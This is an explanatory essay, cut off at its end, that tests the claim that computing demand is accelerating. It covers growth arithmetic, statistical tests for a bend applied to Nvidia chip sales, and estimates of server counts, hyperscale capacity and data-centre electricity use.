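# Whether the growth of computing demand is accelerating: the evidence from cloud-native applications, cryptomining and machine-learning training

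## The claim that computing demand may be accelerating, and what it rests on

Computing demand is the amount of computation that the world's machines carry out in a given period. In principle, one could count it in processor cycles, the ticks of a chip's internal clock. Demand has probably grown exponentially since the first computers, multiplying by about the same factor each year. Every cycle uses electricity, so the rate of growth affects power grids and the climate as well as the computer industry.

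In June 2022, four computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst wrote in *Sustainable Computing* that computing demand is "increasing, and possibly accelerating" (Bashir, Irwin and colleagues, 2022). They pointed to the spread of cloud-native software, to cryptocurrency mining and to the training of state-of-the-art machine-learning models. Their paper is a short essay about carbon emissions, and nearly all of its evidence for acceleration is in one paragraph.

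### Why the authors cared

Bashir and colleagues define demand as "the total number of cycles executed" and start from an identity:

E = d / e

Here E is computing's electricity use in kilowatt-hours, d is demand in cycles, and e is energy efficiency in cycles per kilowatt-hour. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used on its own to predict anything, but it shows that electricity use rises when demand grows faster than efficiency and falls when demand grows more slowly.

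In data centres, demand grew slightly faster than efficiency between 2010 and 2018. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises a study that Koomey co-wrote for *Science*, the most optimistic of those the Amherst paper cites. Over that period, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers, a rough stand-in for d) rose to 6.5 times its starting level, while electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Dividing 6.5 by 1.06 gives the improvement in e, a little over sixfold.

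Carbon emissions also depend on a third growth rate, that of the energy delivered per gram of carbon dioxide. In the United States this energy rose by about 2.33% a year between 2001 and 2017, mostly because gas and wind replaced coal. The paper combines that rate with growth of 0.65% a year in computing's electricity use and calculates that computing's carbon footprint shrank by about 1.64% a year. So on the most favourable figures emissions were falling slightly, because the power supply was getting cleaner. If the grid keeps improving at that rate, emissions will rise once computing's electricity use grows by more than 2.33% a year.

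The paper predicted that efficiency gains would slow. Much of the earlier gain came from moving work out of small, wasteful server rooms and into the big cloud companies' huge "hyperscale" data centres, and that move can happen only once. Google's sites already use only about 1.1 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, and the minimum possible is 1. One estimate was that the efficiency of computers at full load doubled every 1.57 years up to 2010, but a later revision put the doubling time from 2000 on at 2.6 years. Koomey and his co-authors were more hopeful in 2020, estimating that known improvements could hold electricity use roughly flat through the next doubling of demand if governments and industry kept pushing for them. At the pace of the 2010s, however, demand doubles in about three years.

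The worry about rising electricity use depends very little on whether demand is accelerating. If demand and efficiency both grow by 25% a year, electricity use stays flat. If efficiency growth drops to 15% while demand keeps growing at the same rate, electricity use grows by 8.7% a year and doubles in a little over eight years. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) gives figures that fit this pattern. Data-centre workloads rose from 180 million to 800 million, while electricity use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose by between 20% and 70%. Efficiency therefore improved between 2.6-fold and 3.7-fold, which was not enough to offset the growth in workloads. Steady growth in demand with slowing efficiency gains would produce these figures just as well as accelerating demand would.

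The two growth rates are also linked, because more efficient computing is cheaper and people buy more of it when the price falls. If they buy enough more, better efficiency raises total energy use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Bashir and colleagues treat this as a possibility. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that cheaper computation has consistently brought new applications, larger models and heavier use.

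### What stands behind the sentence

The 2022 paper's key claim is that "anecdotal evidence suggests computing demand may be accelerating". Shortly before this, the paper gives two estimates of growth. The study that Koomey summarises found an increase in data-centre capacity from 2010 to 2018 that the paper rounds to sixfold, and the market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that hyperscale capacity had doubled in five years. After the claim, the paper offers cloud-native applications, cryptomining and machine-learning training as evidence, with one citation for each, and then videoconferencing in place of travel, without a citation.

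**Cloud-native software** is built to run in a cloud, a pool of computers that a provider or a company's own staff manage as one. Developers usually split such a program into many small services and pack each into a container, a bundle of the code and whatever it needs to run. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, includes containers and small services of this kind among the examples in the definition on its *Who we are* page. The platform can start more copies of a service when traffic rises and stop them when it falls. A VentureBeat press report, *75% of companies are focusing on cloud-native apps*, is cited to support the argument that much of the cloud's growth is new demand, beyond old work that has moved there. It covers a survey that the software company Tigera commissioned among people who already worked with containers. But the share of companies focusing on cloud-native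 apps doesn't measure how much computation they use, and a firm that repackages an old program in containers may use no more cycles than before.

Cryptocurrency mining is the work of keeping a shared ledger that nobody owns. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions. They guess numbers repeatedly until one guess produces a block that meets the network's condition, and the miner that made it collects new coins and fees. This scheme is called proof of work, and the number of guesses per second across all miners is the hash rate. The software keeps adjusting the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. Extra computation therefore yields no extra blocks, so mining's demand for computing can grow enormously with no growth in the service. The source cited for mining is Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy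 Consumption Index*, which estimates electricity use (E) from miners' income. Converting that into computing demand (d) requires a figure for the efficiency of the mining machines.

**Model training** is the process that gives a machine-learning model its abilities. A computer runs through examples and repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers in the model until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, excluding the computation used when people later run the model. For model training, the claim that computing demand may be accelerating rests on *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), which gives a doubling time of 3.4 months since 2012. That figure is based on data from the company OpenAI, which the AI Index specifies cover only the largest training runs.

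According to the paper, cycles in both mining and training are growing "much faster" than Moore's law, which Intel's *Press Kit* defines as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost.

Bashir and colleagues hedge the claim with "anecdotal", "may" and "possibly", and they advise taking long-run estimates of this kind with a grain of salt. They kept these hedges when they republished the paper in an ACM journal in October 2023. By then, another paper from the same Amherst group had omitted them. *The War of the Efficiencies* (2023) says demand "is expected to accelerate even further", which treats the earlier acceleration as established fact.

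### The arithmetic of growth

People report growth in several forms, which are hard to compare accurately by eye. The growth factor g is the number a quantity is multiplied by in a year, so g = 1.25 means growth of 25%. For two readings n years apart, g is the nth root of the ratio of the later to the earlier.

The doubling time T is the number of years the quantity takes to double if g stays the same. This means g = 2^(1/T) and T = ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

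The continuous rate r is ln g. It is close to the yearly percentage when growth is slow, and the gap widens as growth gets faster.

| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Yearly growth | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 | 15% | 0.14 |
| 3.1 years | 1.25 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 41% | 0.35 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 59% | 0.46 |
| 1 year | 2 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 4 | 300% | 1.39 |

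With continuous rates, the growth rate of E is exactly the growth rate of d minus that of e. Yearly percentages can't be subtracted exactly, which is why 25% growth in demand and 15% growth in efficiency gave 8.7% above (1.25 divided by 1.15 is about 1.087) rather than 10%.

The 2022 paper gives the sixfold rise from 2010 to 2018 as about 22% a year. The correct figure is 25%, because those dates are eight years apart and the eighth root of 6 is 1.25. The calculation seems to include both end years, since spreading the growth over nine years gives both the 22% and the paper's figure of 0.65% a year for the 6% rise in electricity use. The error does not affect the paper's argument, but three percentage points a year is about the size of change that someone looking for acceleration in total demand might hope to detect.

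### Exponential, faster than Moore's law, accelerating

The paragraph in the 2022 paper runs together three statements that need different evidence.

If demand grows exponentially, g stays roughly constant, and the series forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

The claim that demand grows faster than Moore's law is about the level of the growth rate. It means that g is above 1.41, so on the same chart the line for demand is steeper than the line for transistors.

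Demand is accelerating if the growth factor, g, rises from year to year, so that the line bends upward. In a looser, everyday sense, all exponential growth accelerates, since a quantity that doubles yearly adds 100 units, then 200, then 400. "Possibly accelerating" therefore adds something to "exponential" only if it means that g may be rising.

Two invented series, both starting at 100, show how far apart the last two statements are.

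| Year | Series A | A's growth factor | Series B | B's growth factor | Moore's law pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.00 | 110 | 1.10 | 141 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.00 | 127 | 1.15 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 2.00 | 152 | 1.20 | 283 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.00 | 190 | 1.25 | 400 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2.00 | 247 | 1.30 | 566 |

Series A grows far faster than Moore's law without accelerating. Series B accelerates every year, but after five years its value is less than half that in the Moore's law column. A series can also grow faster than Moore's law while its growth slows. If its yearly growth factor fell from 4 to 3 to 2, it would still grow faster than transistor counts in each of those years.

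This mix-up is common. MIT IDE's *2019 AI report tracks profound growth*, a write-up of the AI Index, describes AI's computational power as "accelerating faster" than traditional processor development, citing the 3.4-month doubling. But a fixed doubling time, however short, means a constant growth rate, as in series A. The AI Index data do show the growth rate rising in 2012, before which compute had doubled about every two years. After that, the fitted growth rate is constant.

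The 2022 paper's figures for total demand look rather different from those for mining and training. A sixfold increase in eight years is 25% a year, well below the 41% of Moore's law. The doubling of hyperscale capacity in five years is 15% a year, but it covers different facilities, so the two figures do not establish a trend. Each figure also compares only a start and an end value, which gives an average growth rate but cannot show whether growth sped up, slowed down or held steady in between.

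Bashir and colleagues probably reasoned that if mining and training grow much faster than the rest of computing, their share rises and the growth rate of the total rises with it. That can happen even if neither of them is accelerating. The effect will matter soon, however, only if the fast-growing parts are already large. Yet a page later, while arguing that special-purpose chips will not rescue energy efficiency, Bashir and colleagues write that most computing is still general-purpose and that specialised tasks, such as mining and machine learning, make up only a small fraction of demand. They give the figure that machine learning accounted for 15% of Google's energy use.

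## How to measure computing demand and test for acceleration

Bashir and colleagues define demand in cycles, but their evidence is measured in data-centre capacity, kilowatt-hours, a percentage of companies and arithmetic operations. These quantities can grow at different rates, and growth in one can speed up while growth in another slows, so the choice of unit can determine the result of a test for acceleration.

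### What to count

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of processor clock cycles, and one would be hard to interpret. Until about 2004, chip makers sped up processors largely by raising the clock speed. Heat then prevented further increases, so they put several processors on each chip instead. Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* shows that clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip continued to do so. A modern graphics chip (GPU), the kind that runs most AI, does thousands of operations per cycle, so a count of cycles would miss much of the growth in computing.

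For machine learning, researchers usually count arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual models. Other parts of computing have their own units.

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses | Who publishes figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Ticks of processor clocks | How much work each tick does | Nobody, for the world as a whole |
| Compute instances | Virtual machines or workloads running | How large and how busy each one is | Koomey and co-authors |
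| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | Searching and moving data; the precision of the arithmetic | Epoch AI, for AI models |
| Hashes | Guesses by the miners of one cryptocurrency | All other computing, including coins with a different puzzle | Websites that estimate it from the public ledger |
| Dollars | Spending on machines or cloud services | Changes in price | Companies, in their accounts, and market researchers |
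| Kilowatt-hours | Electricity used | Changes in efficiency | Energy researchers; Digiconomist for Bitcoin |

A unit can miss much of computing and still be good enough to test for acceleration. If instance counts leave out the same half of computing every year, their growth factor is still right, but it becomes wrong if the missing share changes. If spending on computing grows by 30% every year while the price of a unit of computation falls by 20%, the amount bought grows by a factor of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.63. If the yearly price fall slows to 10%, the factor drops to 1.44, although spending still grows by 30%. Electricity use can mislead in the other direction, since its growth can speed up when efficiency gains slow, even if computing grows at a steady rate.

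### Capacity, use and price

Most available series measure capacity, the computation that installed machines could do, because companies report what they buy and build more readily than how busy it is. Capacity and use can grow at different rates for years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* tracks the transatlantic link of the Swiss academic network from May 1996 to February 2001. Traffic grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165%. Over the whole period, traffic rose about twentyfold and capacity about a hundredfold, so the link ended up roughly a fifth as busy as it started. Users were paying for quick responses, which is also why, as Odlyzko notes, people bought fast personal computers and left them idle over 99% of the time.

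AI chips raise the same problem. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the main makers sell, mostly from revenue and other financial disclosures. These estimates don't account for the delay between sale and use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of who uses the chips, alongside older estimates of how many exist and who owns them.

Capacity can be measured as a stock (all the machines in place) or a flow (what buyers add in a quarter or a year), and these can also give different answers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. If no machines were retired, the stock had grown almost fourfold in 2024, so its growth factor fell in 2025. When a flow keeps growing by the same factor, the stock's growth factor eventually approaches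 that of the flow, but a young stock usually grows faster at first.

Economists use the word "demand" differently from Bashir and colleagues. To an economist, demand is the whole relation between price and the quantity people want, while the quantity they buy also depends on supply. Demand in this sense may not have changed if buyers double their purchases because the price has halved, but it has almost certainly grown if they buy more while the price is rising.

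Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when price falls by one per cent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the short-run elasticity for language models just above one, in preliminary estimates. At that value, halving the price would slightly more than double the quantity. Growth in quantity can therefore accelerate simply because prices have started to fall faster.

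Rental prices can reveal demand that usage figures miss, as they did for AI chips in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out. The chip was over three years old by then, and most people in the market had expected its price to fall. When suppliers have sold everything, usage can grow only as fast as they add machines, so it doesn't show how much demand is unmet. But the price rise doesn't prove that demand accelerated, because steadily growing demand will also outrun supply if supply slows down. SemiAnalysis, which sells market data and helps arrange rentals, also reports that higher memory prices made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon projects.

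Price data also need a check for changes in the sample. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price for an older group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The models and providers listed change from month to month, so adding an expensive new chip can raise the median even if no provider raises its prices.

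### Testing for a bend

Nvidia's sales are a convenient example because adding up Epoch AI's estimates for each of its chips gives a quarterly series. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same computing power as the chips sold. The series measures only new capacity from one company, so it can't represent computing demand, but it is real data of the kind that people call explosive.

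| Quarter | Sales (thousands of H100-equivalents) | ln of sales | Growth factor on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 212 | 5.36 | – |
| Q3 2023 | 343 | 5.84 | – |
| Q4 2023 | 450 | 6.11 | – |
| Q1 2024 | 571 | 6.35 | – |
| Q2 2024 | 682 | 6.53 | 3.2 |
| Q3 2024 | 832 | 6.72 | 2.4 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,238 | 7.12 | 2.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,699 | 7.44 | 3.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,897 | 7.55 | 2.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 2,373 | 7.77 | 2.9 |

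On an ordinary chart, sales curve steeply upward, rising by 490,000 between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024 and by 1.54 million over the next year. In logarithms, the same two rises are 0.89 and 1.05, and the ten points lie close to a straight line that represents growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. The last column has no upward trend. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier also removes any seasonal pattern, but leaves no values for the first four quarters.

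**The curved fit.** A regression can put a number on the bend. The usual equation is

ln x = a + bt + ct²

where x is the quantity and t is time in years. The continuous growth rate at time t is b + 2ct, so c above zero means acceleration and c = 0 means plain exponential growth. For the ten quarters, c comes out at −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06. Taken literally, the growth factor fell from about 3.4 to 2.3 over the period. But the 95% range for c runs from about −0.23 to +0.06, so the data are compatible with constant growth, and even with mild acceleration. Ten points are too few to rule that out.

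Standard errors of this kind also assume that each point's deviation from the line is independent of its neighbours' deviations. In most economic and physical series, high readings tend to follow high readings, which makes chance bends look significant. Vera-Valdés (2026) dealt with this problem in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, which asks the same question of climate data but doesn't need a logarithm. After allowing for the persistence of the errors, he required the estimate of c to be at least 2.5 or 2.6 standard errors above zero, instead of the usual 1.96.

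When growth changes abruptly, two straight lines describe it better than one curve. The standard method for finding such a change, a Chow scan, splits the series at every possible date, fits a line to each side, and calculates an F-statistic, which measures how much the split reduces the error relative to the error that remains. The date with the largest F is the candidate for a break. For the ten quarters, with at least three points on each side, the largest F is only 2.3, at the start of 2024, and the second line is flatter than the first.

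Because the scan picks the best date out of many, the largest F needs a stricter threshold than a test at a date chosen beforehand. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, accounts for this with a bootstrap, which simulates many series and scans each one to see how large an F chance alone produces. It found a clear break in one of its two measures in December 2025. The other measure peaked at the same date with an F of 7.2, but the bootstrap put the probability of an F at least that large arising by chance at 0.12, so *TasteVal* kept a single line for that measure.

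A statistically significant break doesn't prove that anything happened on the break date. Vera-Valdés shows mathematically that, given enough data, a break test will also find a break in a trend that bends smoothly.

Starting Nvidia's series a year earlier adds four quarters of slow growth, at 71,000, 74,000, 77,000 and 92,000. The quadratic fit still shows no acceleration, with c at −0.07. But the scan now gives an F of about 35 for a break between the first and second quarters of 2023, when sales more than doubled. The fitted growth factor is 1.4 a year before the break and 2.8 after it. So Nvidia's sales accelerated once, as H100 sales rose sharply, and have grown at a fairly steady rate since. The quadratic fit doesn't show this because a curve with a single bend can't follow slow growth, a jump and then steady growth at a faster rate.

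The end date matters just as much. Vera-Valdés points out that one team detected no acceleration in global warming using data to 2023, while another detected it with over 98% confidence using data to 2024. Repeating a test as new data arrive until it gives a positive result will produce false alarms, and Vera-Valdés corrected for this across 432 overlapping periods.

### How a series misleads

A short period of fast growth can be mistaken for a lasting trend. In the late 1990s, executives and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko found that it had grown about that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, then gone back to doubling about once a year. He tested the claim by calculating what it implied. Doubling every three months multiplies traffic by 16 in a year and by almost 17 million in six years. Starting from the known traffic at the end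 of 1994, each user would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000, when most users had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second.

Nvidia's sales would have misled an analyst in the same way. The curved fit to the seven quarters from Q2 2022 to Q4 2023 gives c = +0.9, about two and a half standard errors above zero. Extended to Q3 2025, that curve predicts sales of nearly a billion H100-equivalents that quarter, about 400 times the actual figure.

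Any successful product grows by a large factor at first because its sales start near zero, so the growth factor of a new category is weak evidence about computing as a whole until the category is large. Sales of the H100 and its close relative the H200 rose from about 6,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to 260,000 a year later, a factor of 43, and then grew by a factor of 3 the following year. Nvidia's total grew only 4.6-fold in that first year, because the new chips were partly replacing older ones.

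A change in what a series covers can look like acceleration. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Google begin in 2022, but those for the other makers begin in the first quarter of 2024. The listed total rises by 73% in that quarter, while the total for Nvidia and Google alone rises by 30%. Epoch AI expects the effect on its long-run growth rate to be minimal, which is probably right for an average over several years. But a step in the middle of the series affects a test for acceleration far more.

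Researchers often keep only the points that beat everything before them, such as the fastest computer or the largest training run. A series like this can never fall, and it describes the frontier rather than the total. The largest run can grow tenfold while the sum of all runs doubles. More frequent releases can also set records more often, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to rule this out by repeating its analysis on all main model releases and on daily values interpolated between records. The results held up in each version, with acceleration in three of its four measures of AI ability.

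*S-shaped adoption.* New technologies often spread along an S-curve, which is close to exponential at first and then levels off as the market fills. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

r(1 − x/K)

where r is the initial rate and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90% of its initial rate, which noisy data can hardly distinguish from an exponential. At half the ceiling the rate has halved, although on an ordinary chart the curve is at its steepest. A share of companies has an obvious ceiling. Once 75% of them are working on cloud-native applications, the share can grow by only another third.

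Analysts can just as easily conclude too early that growth is nearing a limit. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and concluded that the steepest point had already passed. They presented this as a sign of how fragile exponential forecasts are. Two months later, Epoch AI found that growth in the same measure had sped up. It judged candidate curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, which is a harder test than matching the data used to fit them.

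### Earlier tests on computing

The most thorough attempt to test information technology for faster-than-exponential growth is probably Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They took six series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006: information storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and a cost-based version of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, through punch cards and mechanical calculators, and all six consist only of record-holders. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms. Nagy and colleagues let the errors of neighbouring years be correlated and compared four shapes:

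- a single exponential;
- a hyperbola, in which the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero;
- two exponentials joined at a break;
- a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself contains an exponential.

The hyperbola comes from a family of curves with a shape parameter λ. The doubling time changes by about 0.693λ years per year, so λ = 0 gives an exponential, and λ = −0.1 would shorten the doubling time by about seven years over a century. The estimate of λ was significantly below zero in all six series, and the broken line also fit each series better than the exponential did.

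They couldn't say which of the other shapes was right. The broken line beat the hyperbola in five of the six series on a score that penalises extra parameters, but the margins were too small to choose between them. The choice greatly affects a forecast, because the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, and the others never do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates the general point with a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the rate keeps rising by equal steps, the quantity stays finite at every date.

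The result is weaker evidence about computing demand than its title suggests, because the series measure the performance and cost of the best machines, not how much computation people carried out. An upward bend over more than a century may also come largely from the change from mechanical to electronic machines. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own data on processing speed, placed a major break around the Second World War. A break that old is no evidence about the 2010s, and growth slowed in some later series. Figures that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote for memory chips show capacity quadrupling every three years for two decades, then doubling every two years from 1998, then doubling only once between 2006 and 2010. These rates correspond to yearly growth factors of 1.59, 1.41 and 1.19.

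In 2017, Denning and Lewis tried to explain why computing had grown exponentially for so long. They argue that such growth has to happen at three levels together: chips, complete systems and the community of users. Faster chips are of little use in a computer held back by its memory or cooling, and faster computers need enough work to keep them busy. The cost of a chip factory also doubles about every four years, so chipmakers need an expanding market to pay for the next one.

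At the level of users, Denning and Lewis assume that people who have adopted a technology persuade others at a constant rate, which gives exponential growth. If the population is limited, growth follows an S-curve. Growth continues beyond the ceiling because companies jump to a new technology as the old one flattens, and a chain of S-curves can look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Denning and Lewis didn't test for acceleration, and their model doesn't predict any. But it suggests that growth will speed up for a few years after each jump and slow before the next. A sample that begins in a slow period and ends just after a jump will therefore give a value of c above zero.

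## What server counts and electricity use say about total computing

Researchers have estimated total computing either by counting machines or by working back from the electricity the machines use. Neither method gives a yearly series of cycles, but together the estimates cover 1986 to 2025 with a few gaps. Growth sped up in some of those years and slowed in others.

### Counting the world's computers, 1986 to 2007

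*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated how many computing devices people owned each year and multiplied the number of each type by its performance. Older machines were counted at their original speeds, so a personal computer bought in 1995 still added its 1995 performance to the 1998 total.

The unit was millions of instructions per second (MIPS). *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012) explains that it was chosen because most performance figures from the 1980s and 1990s are in MIPS. The ratings favour some chip designs over others, and they don't account for better software, which can do the same task with fewer instructions. Leaving out software does no harm here, since computing demand means the cycles that machines execute, whatever they achieve.

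The inventory covers general-purpose and application-specific computers. General-purpose computers are those that users can direct to different tasks, and they comprise personal computers, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers sit inside other devices, and the inventory includes signal processors, microcontrollers and graphics chips (GPUs). General-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year between 1986 and 2007. The paper's abstract gives 58%, which is the growth per person.

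Hilbert and López give totals for four years, seven years apart, so it's possible to calculate growth for three periods.

| Period | General-purpose computers, growth per year | All computers in the inventory, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 47% | 63% |
| 1993–2000 | 82% | 87% |
| 2000–2007 | 56% | 95% |
| Whole period | 61% | 81% |

General-purpose capacity accelerated in the 1990s and then slowed. A finer measure in the same paper shows the same rise and fall. It divides each year's capacity by the summed capacity of all earlier years back to 1977. If capacity grows by a constant factor g, this ratio settles at g − 1, the ordinary growth rate. If growth changes, the ratio follows with a delay. The ratio was roughly 40% until the early 1990s, peaked at 88% in 1998 and fell to about 60% by the end of the series. Someone who tested the series in 1998 would have found clear acceleration,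 which ended within a few years.

In the last column, growth rose in every period, almost entirely because of GPUs, which made up 97% of the application-specific capacity in 2007. General-purpose machines fell from 41% of the total to 3%. So whether the world's computing capacity was accelerating in 2007 depends on whether GPUs count. They clearly should count now that they run most AI, but leaving them out was reasonable then, because most of them only drew images on screens and Hilbert and López describe this part of the inventory as incomplete.

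All of these figures are for capacity. Hilbert and López also roughly estimated use from the hours people spent at their machines, and found that only 6–9% of general-purpose capacity was in use over the two decades. The true share must be lower, because a computer is mostly idle even when someone is sitting at it. But the estimated share changed too little to affect growth much. Even a steady fall from 9% to 6% would lower the yearly growth rate by only about three percentage points.

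Hilbert's website lists later updates for storage and telecommunications, but none for computing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to estimate computing capacity for later years. Grace (2016) explains that an earlier attempt gave implausibly high totals, largely because hardware was growing so fast when Hilbert and López measured it. At 86% a year, the rate for application-specific machines, capacity would have grown about 270-fold in nine years. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* instead estimates that the capacity of the world's hardware at the end of 2015 was between 1 and 7.5 times the 2007 level, equivalent to growth of 0–25% a year.

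Taken literally, that means growth fell by more than half after 2007, but the evidence is weak. The low end of the group's calculation was below the 2007 inventory, and the group raised it only because the world's stock of hardware had probably not shrunk. AI Impacts notes that Hilbert and López may also have overestimated the starting point.

### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

The next good estimate covers data centres only. It is the *Science* study that Koomey co-wrote, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* by Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020). They built a bottom-up model, which adds up estimates of the servers, storage drives and network equipment in the world's data centres and of the electricity each type uses, then adds an allowance for cooling and other overheads. Koomey lists the main results as multiples of the 2010 level, which give these yearly rates:

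| Quantity | 2018 level (2010 = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 26 | 50% |
| Data-centre internet traffic | 11 | 35% |
| Compute instances | 6.5 | 26% |
| Physical servers | 1.3 | 3% |
| Electricity use | 1.06 | 0.7% |

The figure closest to computing demand is the 26% for compute instances. (The 22% in the 2022 paper also happens to equal the continuous rate for a sixfold rise, since ln 6 divided by 8 is 0.224.)

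The amount of computation in an instance varies widely. An instance may be a large database that keeps a whole server busy or a small program that runs twice a day. The average server ran five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010, partly because operators used more of each machine's idle capacity and partly because servers got faster. The instance count doesn't show how much of the increase came from each.

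As a rough calculation, suppose that servers drew about the same power at full load in both years and that their efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, the rate Koomey found for the period after 2000. The average server would then have been about 8.4 times as fast in 2018. With 1.3 times as many servers, total capacity would have grown elevenfold, or 35% a year, compared with 26% a year for the number of instances. The average instance would have had 1.7 times as much computing power. If the typical instance grew or shrank over time, a gap that size could hide considerable acceleration or make growth seem to accelerate when it didn't.

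This series also covers fewer kinds of machine than the previous one, so the two together don't show that growth fell from 56% to 26%. Servers made up only about 3% of the general-purpose capacity that Hilbert and López counted for 2007. Most of the rest was in personal computers and game consoles, which Masanet and colleagues leave out.

### What the hyperscale figure counts

Bashir and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that hyperscale data centre capacity had doubled in five years, but the title of the Synergy press release they cite gives the number of sites, 541 in mid-2020. Sverdlik (2021), in *Synergy Says Number of Hyperscale Data Centers Doubled Since 2015*, reports on the next edition of the same tally, in which the number of data centres had also doubled, to about 600. The figure of 15% a year is therefore growth in the number of data centres.

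Capacity has grown faster than the number of sites, because new sites are larger. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), the number of sites doubled again in the five years to the end of 2024, while capacity doubled in less than four years, or by at least 19% a year. Synergy measures capacity in megawatts of electrical load, and chips do more computation per megawatt as they improve, so computing capacity must have grown faster still.

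The number of sites grew steadily over the decade, doubling every five years. Growth in capacity may have accelerated. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) reports that hyperscale operators' quarterly capital spending rose by almost 180% in three years, or about 41% a year. Total hyperscale capacity had grown by about 20% a year since early 2018. Spending can also rise because equipment gets more expensive, so this doesn't prove that the capacity added each quarter grew as fast. But if those additions grew by more than about 20% a year, which seems likely, growth in total capacity has accelerated since 2022.

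Part of this growth comes from companies moving work out of their own server rooms. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts hyperscale sites at 48% of world capacity at the end of 2025. Companies' own sites had 32%, down from 56% in 2018, and the remaining 20% was colocation, where companies rent space in a shared building. If colocation also had about 20% in 2018, hyperscale sites had 24%. A fourfold rise in hyperscale capacity that doubled its share would mean total capacity also doubled, growing by 9 or 10% a year. On that assumption, about half of hyperscale's growth rate came from growth in total capacity and the rest from its larger share.

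### Inferring demand from electricity

Electricity is easier to track than computation, and rearranging the identity from the 2022 paper turns one into the other:

d = E × e

The growth factor of computing demand is that of electricity use multiplied by that of efficiency, meaning the computing done per unit of electricity. Estimates of data centres' electricity use are uncertain, but efficiency is harder to estimate.

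The long-run trend in computing efficiency is known as Koomey's law. Koomey (2010) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computations per kilowatt-hour for machines built between 1946 and 2009, from vacuum-tube computers to laptops. Efficiency doubled every 1.6 years, a gain of 54% a year, and the line explained 98% of the variation, so the growth appears to have been steady and exponential.

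Growth in computing efficiency slowed after 2000. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey says he had not originally examined those years in detail, and when he did, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled every 2.6 years, or grown 31% a year. Data from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on this slower line. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the effect by which smaller transistors had also needed proportionally less power. The good fit over 60 years was poor evidence about the last ten because the chart covered nearly twelve powers of ten. By 2009, nine years of slower growth had left efficiency four to five times lower than the old trend predicted, a gap that is hard to see on that scale.

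Efficiency at full load is also only one part of e. It helps to write

e = p × u / PUE

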